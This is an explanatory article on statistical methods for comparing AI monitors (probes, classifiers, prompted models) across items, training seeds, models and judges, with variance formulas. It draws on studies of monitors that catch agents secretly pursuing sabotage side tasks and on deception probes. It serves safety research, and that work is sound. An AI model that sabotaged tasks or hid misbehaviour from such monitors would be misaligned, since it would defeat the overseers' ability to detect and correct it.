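# Statistical power for comparing AI monitors across models and training seeds

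## What does it mean to say that one AI monitor is more accurate than another?

An AI monitor is a system that reads part of another model's activity (its input, written reasoning, output or internal activations) and flags a stated property, such as sabotage of the model's task. The model being observed is called the monitored model. Developers use monitors to detect misuse by customers and misbehaviour by models that act on their own in software environments. Monitors differ enormously in running cost but often only slightly in measured accuracy, so a choice between two of them can depend on a gap of one percentage point. Whether a gap of that size is real or due to chance in the evaluation is a statistical question that can't be answered until we specify what "more accurate" covers.

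### Kinds of monitor

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the monitored model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token of text. The model computes these anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A trained classifier takes text as input instead. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built theirs by replacing the last layer of a language model with a linear classification layer and training the whole model on labelled examples. A prompted language model needs no further training. It receives a transcript with instructions and returns a verdict or a score.

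Monitors that read text also differ in what they read. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes monitors that read only this reasoning, those that read only actions and final answers, and those that read everything.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of monitor. An AI agent received ordinary tasks in a software environment and, in some episodes, an additional instruction to pursue a hidden side task. Fourteen scenarios from a test suite called SHADE-Arena yielded 700 episodes. A language model labelled the steps. Those from the first side-task action onward count as positive, while earlier steps and all steps of honest episodes count as negative. Monitor A is a probe, which scores the agent's activations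 after a follow-up question about what it has just done. Monitor B is a language model that reads the transcript up to the same step, without the agent's reasoning, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The best probe reached 98.7% on a measure called AUROC, and the best text monitor of this kind reached 97.7%. On a second suite, BashArena, with 3,140 episodes, they reached 98.0% and 97.6%.

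### Measures of accuracy

An item is one case that a monitor judges, here one step of an episode. Items with the property the monitor looks for are positive, and the rest are negative. A monitor that produces scores flags the items that score above a threshold, and two rates describe its behaviour at a given threshold. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positive items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of negative items that it flags, and one minus this rate is the true negative rate. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. Out of a thousand such pairs, A puts about 13 in the wrong order and B about 23.

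A monitor can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold that matters. McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with other monitors at detecting high-stakes conversations. Their probes beat a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on AUROC, but the prompted model had higher recall at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

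Some monitors return only a yes or a no, so they have a pair of error rates rather than a curve. In the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short cyberattack requests and wrongly flagged 14.1% of benign security questions, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% and wrongly flagged 6.7%, so neither was better on both rates. To rank such monitors, the team used a weighted error that gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on benign security questions. Flash had a slightly lower weighted error on the whole test set, at 2.04% against 2.21% for Pro, but other weights could reverse the order.

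Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the monitor gets right, also implicitly weights the true positive and true negative rates by how common the property is. Suppose A has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.90, while B has 0.70 and 0.98. If half the items are positive, A is right on 90% of all items and B on 84%. If 5% are positive, A is still right on 90%, but B is right on about 97%.

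Guan and colleagues choose their metric because of this problem. They want to compare different monitored models, and the same model at different points in training, but these misbehave at different rates. Accuracy can shift with that rate, and so can F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). In their example, a monitor's true positive and true negative rates both stay at 0.99 while positives become rarer, and F1 falls sharply. As an illustration, suppose a monitor with those rates reviews 10,000 items. If 5,000 are positive, it makes 4,950 correct flags and 50 false ones, and F1 is 0.99. If only 100 are positive, it makes 99 correct flags and 99 false ones, so precision drops to one half and F1 to about 0.66. F1 can also be misleadingly high, because a monitor that flags everything can score well when most items are positive.

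Their replacement is g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. In the example it stays at 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98 whatever the share of positives. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags by coin toss scores 0.25. But the product is stable only if both rates are, and a model that misbehaves less often may also misbehave less blatantly, which would make its misbehavior harder to detect and lower the true positive rate. The product also doesn't settle how to weigh missed attacks against false alarms. On short attacks and benign security questions, the two Gemini monitors nearly tie, with products of 0.785 and 0.784, although one misses nearly twice as many attacks and the other raises twice as many false alarms.

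Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is just as insensitive to changes in the share of positives. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score eight language models that look for errors in physics solutions.

A variant of g-mean² is used for intervention tests, in which researchers run the monitored model with and without some added element and ask whether the monitor can tell that it made a difference. Guan and colleagues give the example of a hint that names one of four options, where the model picks that option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. Some answers would have matched the hint anyway, so nobody can tell which ones it caused, but the 60-point rise implies that it caused at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the matching answers. The monitor therefore gets a true positive rate of 1 if it flags at least 71%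 of the matching answers, and otherwise the share it flags divided by 0.71. The score is this rate times the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs without the hint and one for runs with the hint in which the model chose another option. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adopts the formula and explains that it uses two true negative rates because a monitor should not score well merely by avoiding false positives on runs without the hint.

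So two papers can use "g-mean²" for different quantities. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the plain product of recall and the true negative rate. In another group of OpenAI's tests, which has no sound negatives, the true negative rate is set to 1 by convention, so g-mean² equals recall.

### Three things called a seed

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. Papers that report results "over five seeds" can mean quite different experiments.

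The training seed of the monitored model fixes its initial parameters and the order of its training data. Changing the seed means training the model again, which is expensive, and large developers often don't do it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a family of models of increasing size, each trained once. The medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend, and OpenAI says variation between training runs could be the reason.

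The monitor's training seed does the same for a probe or a trained classifier, and varying it takes a tiny fraction of the compute. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design in their main comparison on 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) used five seeds and kept the same four monitored models throughout. The seed also changes which examples go into the training, validation and test sets, so the spread over the five runs combines variation from training with variation from the choice of test examples. It doesn't measure how the results would change if someone retrained one of the four monitored models.

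A single response is also random, because a language model draws each token from a probability distribution. The same prompt can yield an honest answer once and a dishonest one the next time. A prompted monitor's verdict can vary in the same way, unless the researchers set its temperature to 0, which makes it pick the most likely token and nearly always give the same verdict. Yeadon and colleagues did this for seven of their eight monitors. The provider of the eighth, Kimi K3, fixes the temperature at 1, so they call its results a single draw. McKenzie and colleagues show no error bars for their prompted monitors because they consider the method fully deterministic. They are right about repeated runs on the same conversations, but a new set of conversations would still have given a different score.

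### How far the claim reaches

The claim that monitor A is more accurate than monitor B can be about one trained model, the models that a given training recipe produces, or models in general. The evidence for the narrowest claim is a sample of items and responses from the one model. A claim about the recipe also requires accounting for variation between training runs, because another run might have produced a model whose activations or reasoning suit B better. A claim about models in general requires accounting for the choice of models as well.

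Statisticians call a factor fixed when the study includes exactly the cases the claim is about, and random when the cases represent a larger population. Items are nearly always random, because researchers want to draw conclusions about more than those 700 episodes. Models and training runs can be fixed or random, depending on the claim.

| Claim: A is more accurate than B... | Random factors | Fixed factors |
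|---|---|---|
| on this trained model | items, sampled responses | the model and its one training run |
| on models from this recipe | items, sampled responses, training runs of the monitored model | the recipe |
| on models in general | items, sampled responses, training runs, models | none on the side of the monitored model |

The monitors are ambiguous in the same way. "A" could mean one finished probe or a method for making probes. If it means a method, the monitor's training seed is a random factor in every row of the table.

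Yeadon and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling the 79 physics questions, and they are unusually explicit that their eight monitors are a panel they selected, not a sample of possible monitors. *RealGuard* (2026) compares three training runs of a new safety classifier with the published score of an older one, GuardReasoner, at each of three model sizes. For the smallest size, the F1 score improves by 1.21 points, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.62. The test treats the older score as fixed, so the result is that the new recipe beats that particular GuardReasoner checkpoint. The interval does not account for the possibility that a second training run of GuardReasoner might have scored higher or lower.

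Averaging over seeds does not by itself make the seed a random factor. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports means over three seeds but resamples only the requests to compute its intervals. Its interval of 0.827 to 0.941 for a recall of 0.889 therefore accounts for variation across requests but not across seeds. *SceneFactory-3D* (2026), a study of simulated traffic, resamples the simulated worlds to compute an interval for a single frozen checkpoint and separately summarizes the variation across four training seeds.

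The narrow claim can be true of one monitor while the wider claims are true of the other. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares methods for shrinking language models, found that in 5 of 8 comparisons the better method depended on the seed.

### The statistical terms, on one small example

Suppose monitors A and B judge the same 500 transcripts, all of which contain sabotage. A flags 450 and B flags 430, so A's true positive rate is 4 percentage points higher. Only A is right on 40 transcripts, only B is right on 20, and they agree on the other 440.

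The standard error is the standard deviation that the estimated difference would have if someone repeated the study many times with new transcripts. We can estimate it by scoring each transcript +1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right and 0 elsewhere. These scores have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.344. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 500 gives a standard error of 0.0154, or about 1.5 points.

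A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 1.0 to 7.0 points. Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true difference. The significance level is the risk the researcher accepts of finding a "significant" difference, in either direction, when A and B are equally good. It is usually 5%, or one study in twenty. This interval excludes zero, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

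Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. If A's true advantage were 2 points, a study like this one would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the study would detect with a chosen power, by convention 80%. It is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power), which is 4.3 points here. The observed difference of 4 points is smaller than that but still significant. This is possible because the minimum detectable effect describes the design's chance of detecting a true difference before anyone has seen the data. If the true difference were exactly 4 points, the study's power would be about 74%.

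All these numbers apply to the narrowest claim, which is about one trained model. Suppose that A's true advantage also varies between training runs of the monitored model, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The two variances add, so the standard error from a single run is about 3.4 points for a claim about the training recipe. The interval widens to between −2.6 and 10.6 and now includes zero. A study with one training run cannot estimate this standard deviation, however many transcripts it collects.

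## How do items, models and training seeds each add to the error?

The last example combined two sources of error, the choice of 500 transcripts and the single training run of the monitored model. A claim about models in general adds a third, the choice of models. To support such a claim, a study needs several monitored models, ideally with several training runs of each, and uses the same items for every run. The three sources add very different amounts to the standard error.

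### A formula for the standard error

Suppose a study trains each of M monitored models with S different seeds and gives the same n items (task prompts) to all M × S training runs. Each run produces its own transcript for each item. Two finished monitors, A and B, judge every transcript. For each transcript, let d be the score from the last example, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The estimated difference in accuracy is the average of d over all M × S × n transcripts.

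Each value of d is the sum of six parts:

d = mean difference + model effect + seed effect + item effect + model-by-item effect + residual

The quantity of interest is the mean difference, which is A's average advantage over all the models, runs and items that the study could have used. The model effect is how far A's advantage on one model departs from that mean, and the seed effect is a further shift for one training run of that model. The item effect is the tendency of some items to favour A on every model, perhaps because the evidence of sabotage is in text that only A reads. The model-by-item effect is an item's tendency to favour A on one model only. The residual is everything else, including the randomness of the single response and any tendency of an item to favour A in just one training run.

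Each kind of effect has a variance, called a variance component. To find the variance of the average, we count how many independent values of each effect go into it. A model's effect is the same in all S × n rows of data for that model, so averaging over those rows doesn't reduce it, and only averaging over the M models does. There are MS seed effects, n item effects, Mn model-by-item effects and MSn residuals. If all of these are independent, their variances add:

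Var = σ²_model/M + σ²_seed/(MS) + σ²_item/n + σ²_model×item/(Mn) + σ²_residual/(MSn)

The table applies the formula to an illustrative study with three models, three training runs per model and 500 items. The component values are invented.

| Source | Variance component | Independent draws | Contribution to Var |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0009 (standard deviation 0.03) | 3 | 0.000300 |
| Training seed within model | 0.0009 (standard deviation 0.03) | 9 | 0.000100 |
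| Item | 0.02 | 500 | 0.000040 |
| Model-by-item | 0.02 | 1,500 | 0.000013 |
| Residual | 0.10 | 4,500 | 0.000022 |
| Sum | 0.1418 | | about 0.00048 |

The components sum to about 0.14, so exactly one of the two monitors is right on roughly 14% of transcripts (d² is 1 on those transcripts and 0 on the rest). The model and seed components are by far the smallest in the table, but they account for 84% of the variance of the average because the study averages over so few models and runs.

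The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. Doubling the number of items would reduce it to 2.1 points, and adding more could never bring it below 2.0.

An analyst who treated the 4,500 rows as independent would divide 0.1418 by 4,500 and take the square root, getting a standard error of 0.006. The 95% interval would then extend 1.1 points to either side of the estimate instead of 4.3. If A and B were equally accurate on average, this analysis would find a statistically significant difference in about 61% of studies.

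The standard error is smaller for narrower claims. If the claim is only about these nine training runs, the model and seed terms drop out and the standard error is 0.9 points. If it is about the training recipes of these three models, only the model term drops out and the standard error is 1.3 points. Even 0.9 is larger than the naive 0.6, because the nine transcripts for each item share that item's effect and so carry less information than transcripts for nine different items.

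Someone who wants to generalise over training settings, such as the learning rate, has to count them as another random factor, which the formula does not include. In a 2022 tutorial, Riezler and Hagmann reanalysed a comparison of machine translation systems. With three training seeds per system, both methods of fine-tuning on human feedback differed significantly from the baseline on very long sentences, with p-values below 0.001. When they included 768 trained versions of each fine-tuned system, which differed in learning rate and three other training settings as well as the seed, no difference remained significant.

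### Crossed factors, nested factors and pairing

The number of independent draws depends on how the factors combine. Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other. Items and models are crossed here because every model gets every item. A factor is nested in another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Training seeds are nested in models, since seed 1 of a Llama model and seed 1 of a Qwen model have only the number in common. Three seeds on each of three models therefore make nine seed draws.

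Items could also be nested in models, with each model getting its own 500 items. The study would then average over 1,500 item effects instead of 500. In the example, this lowers the standard error only from 2.2 to 2.1 points and requires writing and labelling three times as many items. The analyst also can no longer distinguish an item that favours A on every model from one that favours A on a single model.

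The formula contains no term for item difficulty. If a transcript is so subtle that both monitors miss it, d is 0, just as it is on an obvious transcript that both catch. Anything that raises or lowers the accuracy of both monitors equally cancels out of the difference. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) derives the same result for psychology experiments in which every participant takes part under both conditions. Variation in participants' overall scores doesn't add to the standard error of the difference between conditions, and only variation in how they respond to the change of condition does.

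This works only if both monitors judge the same transcripts from the same training runs. In the earlier example with 500 sabotage transcripts, the standard error was 1.5 points. If A and B had judged separate sets of 500 and each flagged the same share as before, it would have been 2.1 points.

Variation from the monitors' own training does not cancel when A and B are training methods, because each training run belongs to only one method. The formula then gains a term for each method, equal to the variance in accuracy between its runs divided by the number of runs. For example, if each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs and the researchers train a monitor five times with each method, the two terms together add 0.00004, as much as the item term in the table.

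### The ceiling on power

Psychologists encountered the problem of two random factors in experiments on language, which sample both participants and words. The usual analysis averages over the words and compares the difference between conditions with the variation between participants. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert H. Clark criticised this analysis as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". It supports a conclusion about other participants, but only for the words in the experiment.

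Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure how often tests that account for only one of the samples give false positives. In extreme cases the rate was at least ten times the intended rate, which is in line with the 61% in the illustration above. They also simulated min F′, a statistic that accounts for both samples. It avoids the inflated false positive rate but is very conservative when one sample adds little variance. Schuurman (2011), in teaching slides, gives an example in which a difference is significant across participants and marginally significant across items, but not significant by min F′ (p = 0.195).

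Schuurman also reports a later objection to Clark, that carefully matching the words between conditions greatly reduces the bias. Pairing is the most complete form of matching, since both monitors judge the same items. It accounts for differences in difficulty, but some items may still favour one monitor, so the formula includes an item term.

Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed in 2014 that when participants and stimuli are crossed, adding participants typically raises power only towards a maximum well below 100%. That maximum depends on the sample of stimuli and may be low. In a monitor study, the items correspond to the participants, since they are numerous and easy to add, and the models and training runs correspond to the small sample of stimuli. If A's true advantage in the illustrative study were 4 points, the power would be about 45% with 500 items and about 52% with an unlimited number.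 Both figures rely on the normal distribution and are somewhat too high for a study with three models.

Medical imaging has a standard design for this situation, the multi-reader multi-case study. Several doctors (the readers) assess the same images (the cases) in two ways, such as with and without software assistance. The US Food and Drug Administration paper *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (Wen and Gallas, 2023) treats readers and cases as random effects and the way of reading as a fixed effect. It models the difference between one doctor's two readings of a case as the sum of a mean, a reader effect, a case effect and a residual.

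This is the formula for d with fewer terms. The two ways of reading correspond to the two monitors, and the cases to the items. The readers correspond to the training runs of the monitored model, because there are only a few runs and each is paired with every item. If the readers came from several hospitals, the hospitals would correspond to models and the readers within each hospital to training seeds.

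### The choice of judge and prompt

Monitors are scored against labels that often come from another language model, as in the comparison of probes and text monitors by Hollinsworth and colleagues. A wrong label reverses the sign of d on items where the monitors disagree and has no effect where they agree. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, the expected difference between the monitors shrinks to 90% of its true size.

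Systematic errors are more troublesome. A strict judge labels borderline transcripts as misbehaviour, which benefits whichever monitor flags more, while a lenient judge benefits the other. So unless the claim is only about agreement with one particular judge, the choice of judge is another random factor, which adds a term equal to the variance between judges divided by the number of judges. More items don't reduce this term, because a judge applies the same standard to every item. Similarly, if the claim is about prompted monitors in general, one model with one prompt is a sample of one.

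*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much judges contribute to error on AILuminate, a benchmark for the safety of model responses. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four language models, using several wordings of the judge prompt and repeating each rating. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score. Disagreement about particular responses added 16.7%, and the judges' different reactions to the prompt wording added 12.4%. Prompt wording by itself and variation between repetitions each contributed less than 0.5%. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, and that running five prompts with eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%.

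Messing also shows that collecting more data can make an interval less trustworthy. The test used 4,676 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses, with three judges and five prompts. Messing computed ordinary 95% intervals from one judge with one prompt and checked how often they contained the average over all fifteen combinations. They contained it reasonably often with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. More pairs narrow the interval around that one combination's average, which can differ from the average of all fifteen.

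The small share for prompt wording depends on which wordings the researcher includes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, four wordings together contributed 2.7% of the variance. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many responses that were cut off for length. If Messing had included it and counted those responses as wrong, the share would have been 70%.

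For agents, Messing counts the surrounding software, called the harness, as part of the prompt. In data from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, the effect of a harness on a particular model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included variation from the harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

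Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *CyclicJudge*. They had five models answer the 80 questions of the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, then had the same five models score all the answers from 1 to 10. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance between judges was 0.339. With one judge and one answer per question, the questions, the answers and the residual noise together add only 0.016 to the variance of the average score. Using ten times as many questions would therefore lower the total variance from 0.355 to 0.341.

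In their formula, the judge term disappears once all five judges take part, because they define the true score as the average of those five, which makes the judges a fixed factor. For a claim that should hold with other judges as well, the term would only shrink to a fifth of its single-judge value. They also found that assigning judges to answers in rotation uses the whole panel without having every judge score every answer. With five judge calls per question, the top model differed from the panel's choice in 20% of simulated evaluations, compared with 51% with a single judge.

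The percentages from Messing and from Zhu and colleagues apply to one system's score and are too pessimistic for comparisons between systems. A judge who gives every system half a point less doesn't change the difference between two scores, but a judge's preference for particular systems does.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separates this preference from general strictness. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on a scale from 0 to 5, three times per response. The items came from three public benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand selected because its items separate systems well. With a single judge and 30 items from MT-Bench, two systems must differ by 0.63 points for the difference to be significant. With 80 items the threshold is still 0.54, and all 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected from published papers were smaller.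 With unlimited items, the threshold would be between 0.40 and 1.09 points across the four sets. These thresholds are 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would be significant only about half the time, and 80% power requires a difference about 1.4 times as large.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judges and on the question they get. Anand calculates that with one judge from the panel of nine, at most 60% of the variance in the systems' average MT-Bench scores reflects real differences between the systems, however many items there are. The nine include a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, and without these three the limit rises to 80%. In a smaller experiment with 11 systems and four judges, Anand asked the judges which of two responses was better instead of asking for a score, and the limit rose to 98.6%. But a system then won 8.6 percentage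 points more often when its response came first.

These three papers show that the judge term can be large, but none of them compares monitors, so a team that does has to measure the term with its own judges. There is reason to expect that the term matters, because labelling one transcript at a time resembles Anand's scoring task more than it resembles choosing between two responses.

Averaging over judges reduces the variance as the formula predicts. When Anand formed panels of two and three judges, the remaining variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value. The judges have to be different models, though. Accessing the same model through a second provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as using different current models.

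### Estimating the components

Analysis of variance is the classical way to estimate the components in the formula, and it works by subtraction. In the illustrative study, the analyst first averages d over the 500 items for each training run. Runs of the same model share the model effect and the items, so their averages differ only because of the seed and the residual. The expected variance between them is σ²_seed + σ²_residual/n, or 0.0009 + 0.0002. The 4,500 individual values give a good estimate of the residual component, and subtracting σ²_residual/n leaves the seed component. The expected variance between the three model averages is σ²_model + σ²_seed/S + σ²_model×item/n + σ²_residual/(Sn), and subtracting all but the first term leaves the model component.

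The alternative is a mixed model, which estimates all components at once, usually by a method called restricted maximum likelihood. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the model for this study is

`d ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|model:seed) + (1|item) + (1|model:item)`

where the 1 stands for the mean difference and each bracket for one component. Messing uses this method. Anand prefers analysis of variance because it is fast enough to repeat hundreds of times, but notes that it sometimes gives a negative estimate for a variance that is close to zero, which restricted maximum likelihood avoids. If some runs lack some items, the simple subtractions no longer work, and Wen and Gallas give versions for such incomplete designs.

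Some components of the error cannot be separated without repeated measurements. Judd and colleagues point out that with one observation per participant and condition, a participant's individual reaction to the condition is inseparable from random error. Likewise, with one response per item and run in the monitor study, the analyst cannot separate the randomness of the response from an item's tendency to favour A in that run. This does not affect the standard error, because the formula divides both by MSn. The distinction matters only for deciding whether to sample several responses per item. Researchers who do so should check that the responses are new. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated calls returned an identical stored answer, which made the random variation look like zero.

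The small number of runs is a much bigger difficulty. A variance estimated from three values has two degrees of freedom, meaning it uses only two independent deviations from the average. If three runs of one model give a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 1.6 to 19 points, assuming normally distributed effects. In 22% of such studies, the estimated standard deviation is less than half the true value.

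The illustrative study estimates seed variance more precisely. Its three models with three runs each provide six degrees of freedom if the seed variance is the same for all models, which narrows the interval for the seed standard deviation to between 1.9 and 6.6 points. The variance between models still has only two degrees of freedom. In about a quarter of studies with this design, analysis of variance would estimate the model component as zero or negative, even though the true standard deviation between models is 3 points. An analyst who accepted that estimate would remove the largest term from the standard error.

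## How much do monitor scores vary between training runs and between models?

The illustrative study used invented standard deviations of 3 percentage points, both between models and between training runs. Planning a real study requires measured values. These are easy to obtain for the monitor's own training, which takes little compute to repeat. The two studies below that retrained the monitored model measured its behavior, not how accurately a monitor judges it.

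### Retraining the monitor

In an appendix to their Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues tested ten probe architectures on 12 public classification tasks, such as recognising news about politics or judging whether an answer is truthful. The probes read the activations of Gemma-2 9B, and each architecture was trained with 100 seeds per task. On average, the best seed's test AUROC was 0.011 above the median seed's. The gap ranged from 0.007 for an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, to 0.014 for a linear probe. The median seed's AUROC was 0.933 for the best architecture and 0.824 for the worst, a difference of 0.109, so architecture seemed to matter ten times as much as the seed. The team concludes that developers should search for a good architecture before they spend much effort on seeds.

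Most of that difference comes from one badly trained linear probe, which scored 0.824. The team attributes the low score to its training settings, which it had tuned for probes with at least 10 or 100 times more parameters. An ordinary logistic regression from earlier work, which is also linear, did far better on the same tasks. The other nine architectures are only about 0.02 apart when averaged over the nine tasks for which the paper lists scores. A seed gap of 0.011 is about half that range, so it is no longer negligible.

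The 0.011 gap between the best and median of 100 seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.004, because the best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the median. With five seeds, the same standard deviation would produce a gap of only about 0.005. Using 0.011 as the standard deviation in the variance formula would overstate the seed variance about sixfold.

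A best-minus-median gap can also greatly understate how much seeds vary if researchers pick the best seed on validation data. Kramár and colleagues picked seeds this way for their main task, detecting cyberattack requests, which they score with the weighted error described earlier. In the typical architecture, the seed with the lowest validation error had a test error 0.003 lower than the median seed's. For a linear probe that tracks a moving average over tokens, the chosen seed's test error was slightly worse than the median, at 0.086 against 0.084, although the best seed on the test data reached 0.047. The gap for this probe is close to zero because validation error predicted test error poorly, even though the seeds differed.

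The effect of the seed also differed greatly between architectures. A linear probe that averages over tokens had a median test error of 0.064 and a best of 0.061. The attention probe had a median of 0.038 and a best of 0.018, and one variant that takes the highest-scoring tokens had a median of 0.076 and a best of 0.022. Dividing the gap between median and best by 2.5, as before, gives standard deviations of about 0.001, 0.008 and 0.022. A standard deviation from one probe design is therefore a weak basis for planning a study of another.

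All the cyberattack test sets deliberately differ from the training data, and such a shift tends to increase the spread between seeds. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*) measured this with probes that use a model's activations to predict how likely its answer is to be correct. They score a probe by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the answers improves as those the probe rates least reliable are discarded. PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table gives the standard deviation of PRR over five seeds for probes on Llama-3.1-8B. SciQ is a set of science questions.

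| Layer and test data | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a mix of other datasets | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, SciQ | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Final layer, SciQ | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Middle layer, average of three datasets | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

After training on a different task, the final-layer probe scored −0.33, much worse than chance, in the single run used for the main results, but it averaged −0.02 over five runs. Averaging over three datasets reduces the spread between seeds by a factor of roughly √3, as we would expect if a seed's effects on different datasets were nearly independent.

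Stacey and colleagues regard the reduced spread as support for reporting their main results from one seed. It does support their broad finding that probes lose most of their accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't support close rankings. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and one run per method, two methods' scores must differ by about 0.14 to be significantly different. In the main results for Llama, six methods trained on a different task score between 0.20 and 0.24 on the short-answer datasets. If they vary as much as the probe in the table, none of the differences between them is significant.

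### The spread of a difference between two monitors

Comparing monitors requires the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, which the five-seed study by Oldfield and colleagues provides. Their monitors are small trainable additions to the monitored model. Each is switched on after the model answers and predicts whether a hint or an injected instruction changed the answer. To test whether access to the original computation helps, the study compares a monitor that reads the internal state from the original run with three controls that read the state from a replay with paraphrased text, a different chat format or an added system prompt.

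In the first task, the model reads an online anecdote from the Scruples dataset and judges whether the writer was in the wrong. The prompt includes a hint. The monitor with original access beat the best control by 0.004 to 0.014 AUROC across four models, each with 858 to 1,010 test items. In the second task, an agent decides whether to accept a proposed code change that comes with an injected note of approval.

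The paper gives 95% intervals for the differences within each seed, and the standard deviations can be calculated from the widths of those intervals. For comparisons with the three controls, the standard deviations are between 0.003 and 0.009 on Scruples and between 0.006 and 0.023 on the code task. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a probe with a text monitor on SHADE-Arena and found a difference of 0.010. If results varied as much between seeds there as on Scruples, that difference would be between one and four standard deviations of a single run.

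Pairing monitors by seed makes the difference between their scores much less variable. For Gemma-4-31B, the scores of the monitor with original access and the one with the added system prompt each have a standard deviation of about 0.01. If they varied independently, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, but the measured value is 0.003. The two monitors share the same training and test examples under each seed, so an easy test set raises both scores.

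Each seed also reshuffles the data, so even the paired values do not isolate the effect of training. On the code task with Gemma-4-12B, the average test set had 86 positive and 241 negative items. Sampling that many items gives an AUROC of 0.80 a standard error of about 0.03, by the usual approximation. The monitor with original access scored 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02 over the five seeds, so the choice of test items could explain all of its variation. Using such a standard deviation as the seed term and then adding an item term counts the variation from items twice.

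The amount of variation also depends on the metric. On Scruples with Gemma-4-31B, the monitor with original access has a standard deviation of 0.01 in AUROC but 0.03 in F1. An AUROC close to 1 has little room to vary, while F1 also depends on the threshold, which the team resets for each seed using that seed's validation data. Standard deviations for AUROC therefore probably understate the variation in a comparison at a fixed threshold.

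### Choices made before training

Two versions of a monitor can differ in more than their seeds. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 linear probes for deception on Gemma 2 9B. For each probe, they presented the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The probes used different combinations of instruction pair, training facts, layer and selection of tokens, and the team used analysis of variance to divide up the variation in AUROC.

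The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation. The layer explained 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and token selection 0.6%, which leaves 23.6% unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained almost the same share, 71.0%.

None of these four factors is a training seed, so the analysis does not measure how much seeds matter. The unexplained 23.6% is not an estimate of seed variance either, because it includes interactions, such as an instruction pair that works well only with certain training facts. The seed may hardly matter for this kind of probe, which is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Such a regression has a single best solution, so training should reach the same probe from any starting point unless the seed also changes the data. This is not guaranteed for the attention probes in the Gemini study.

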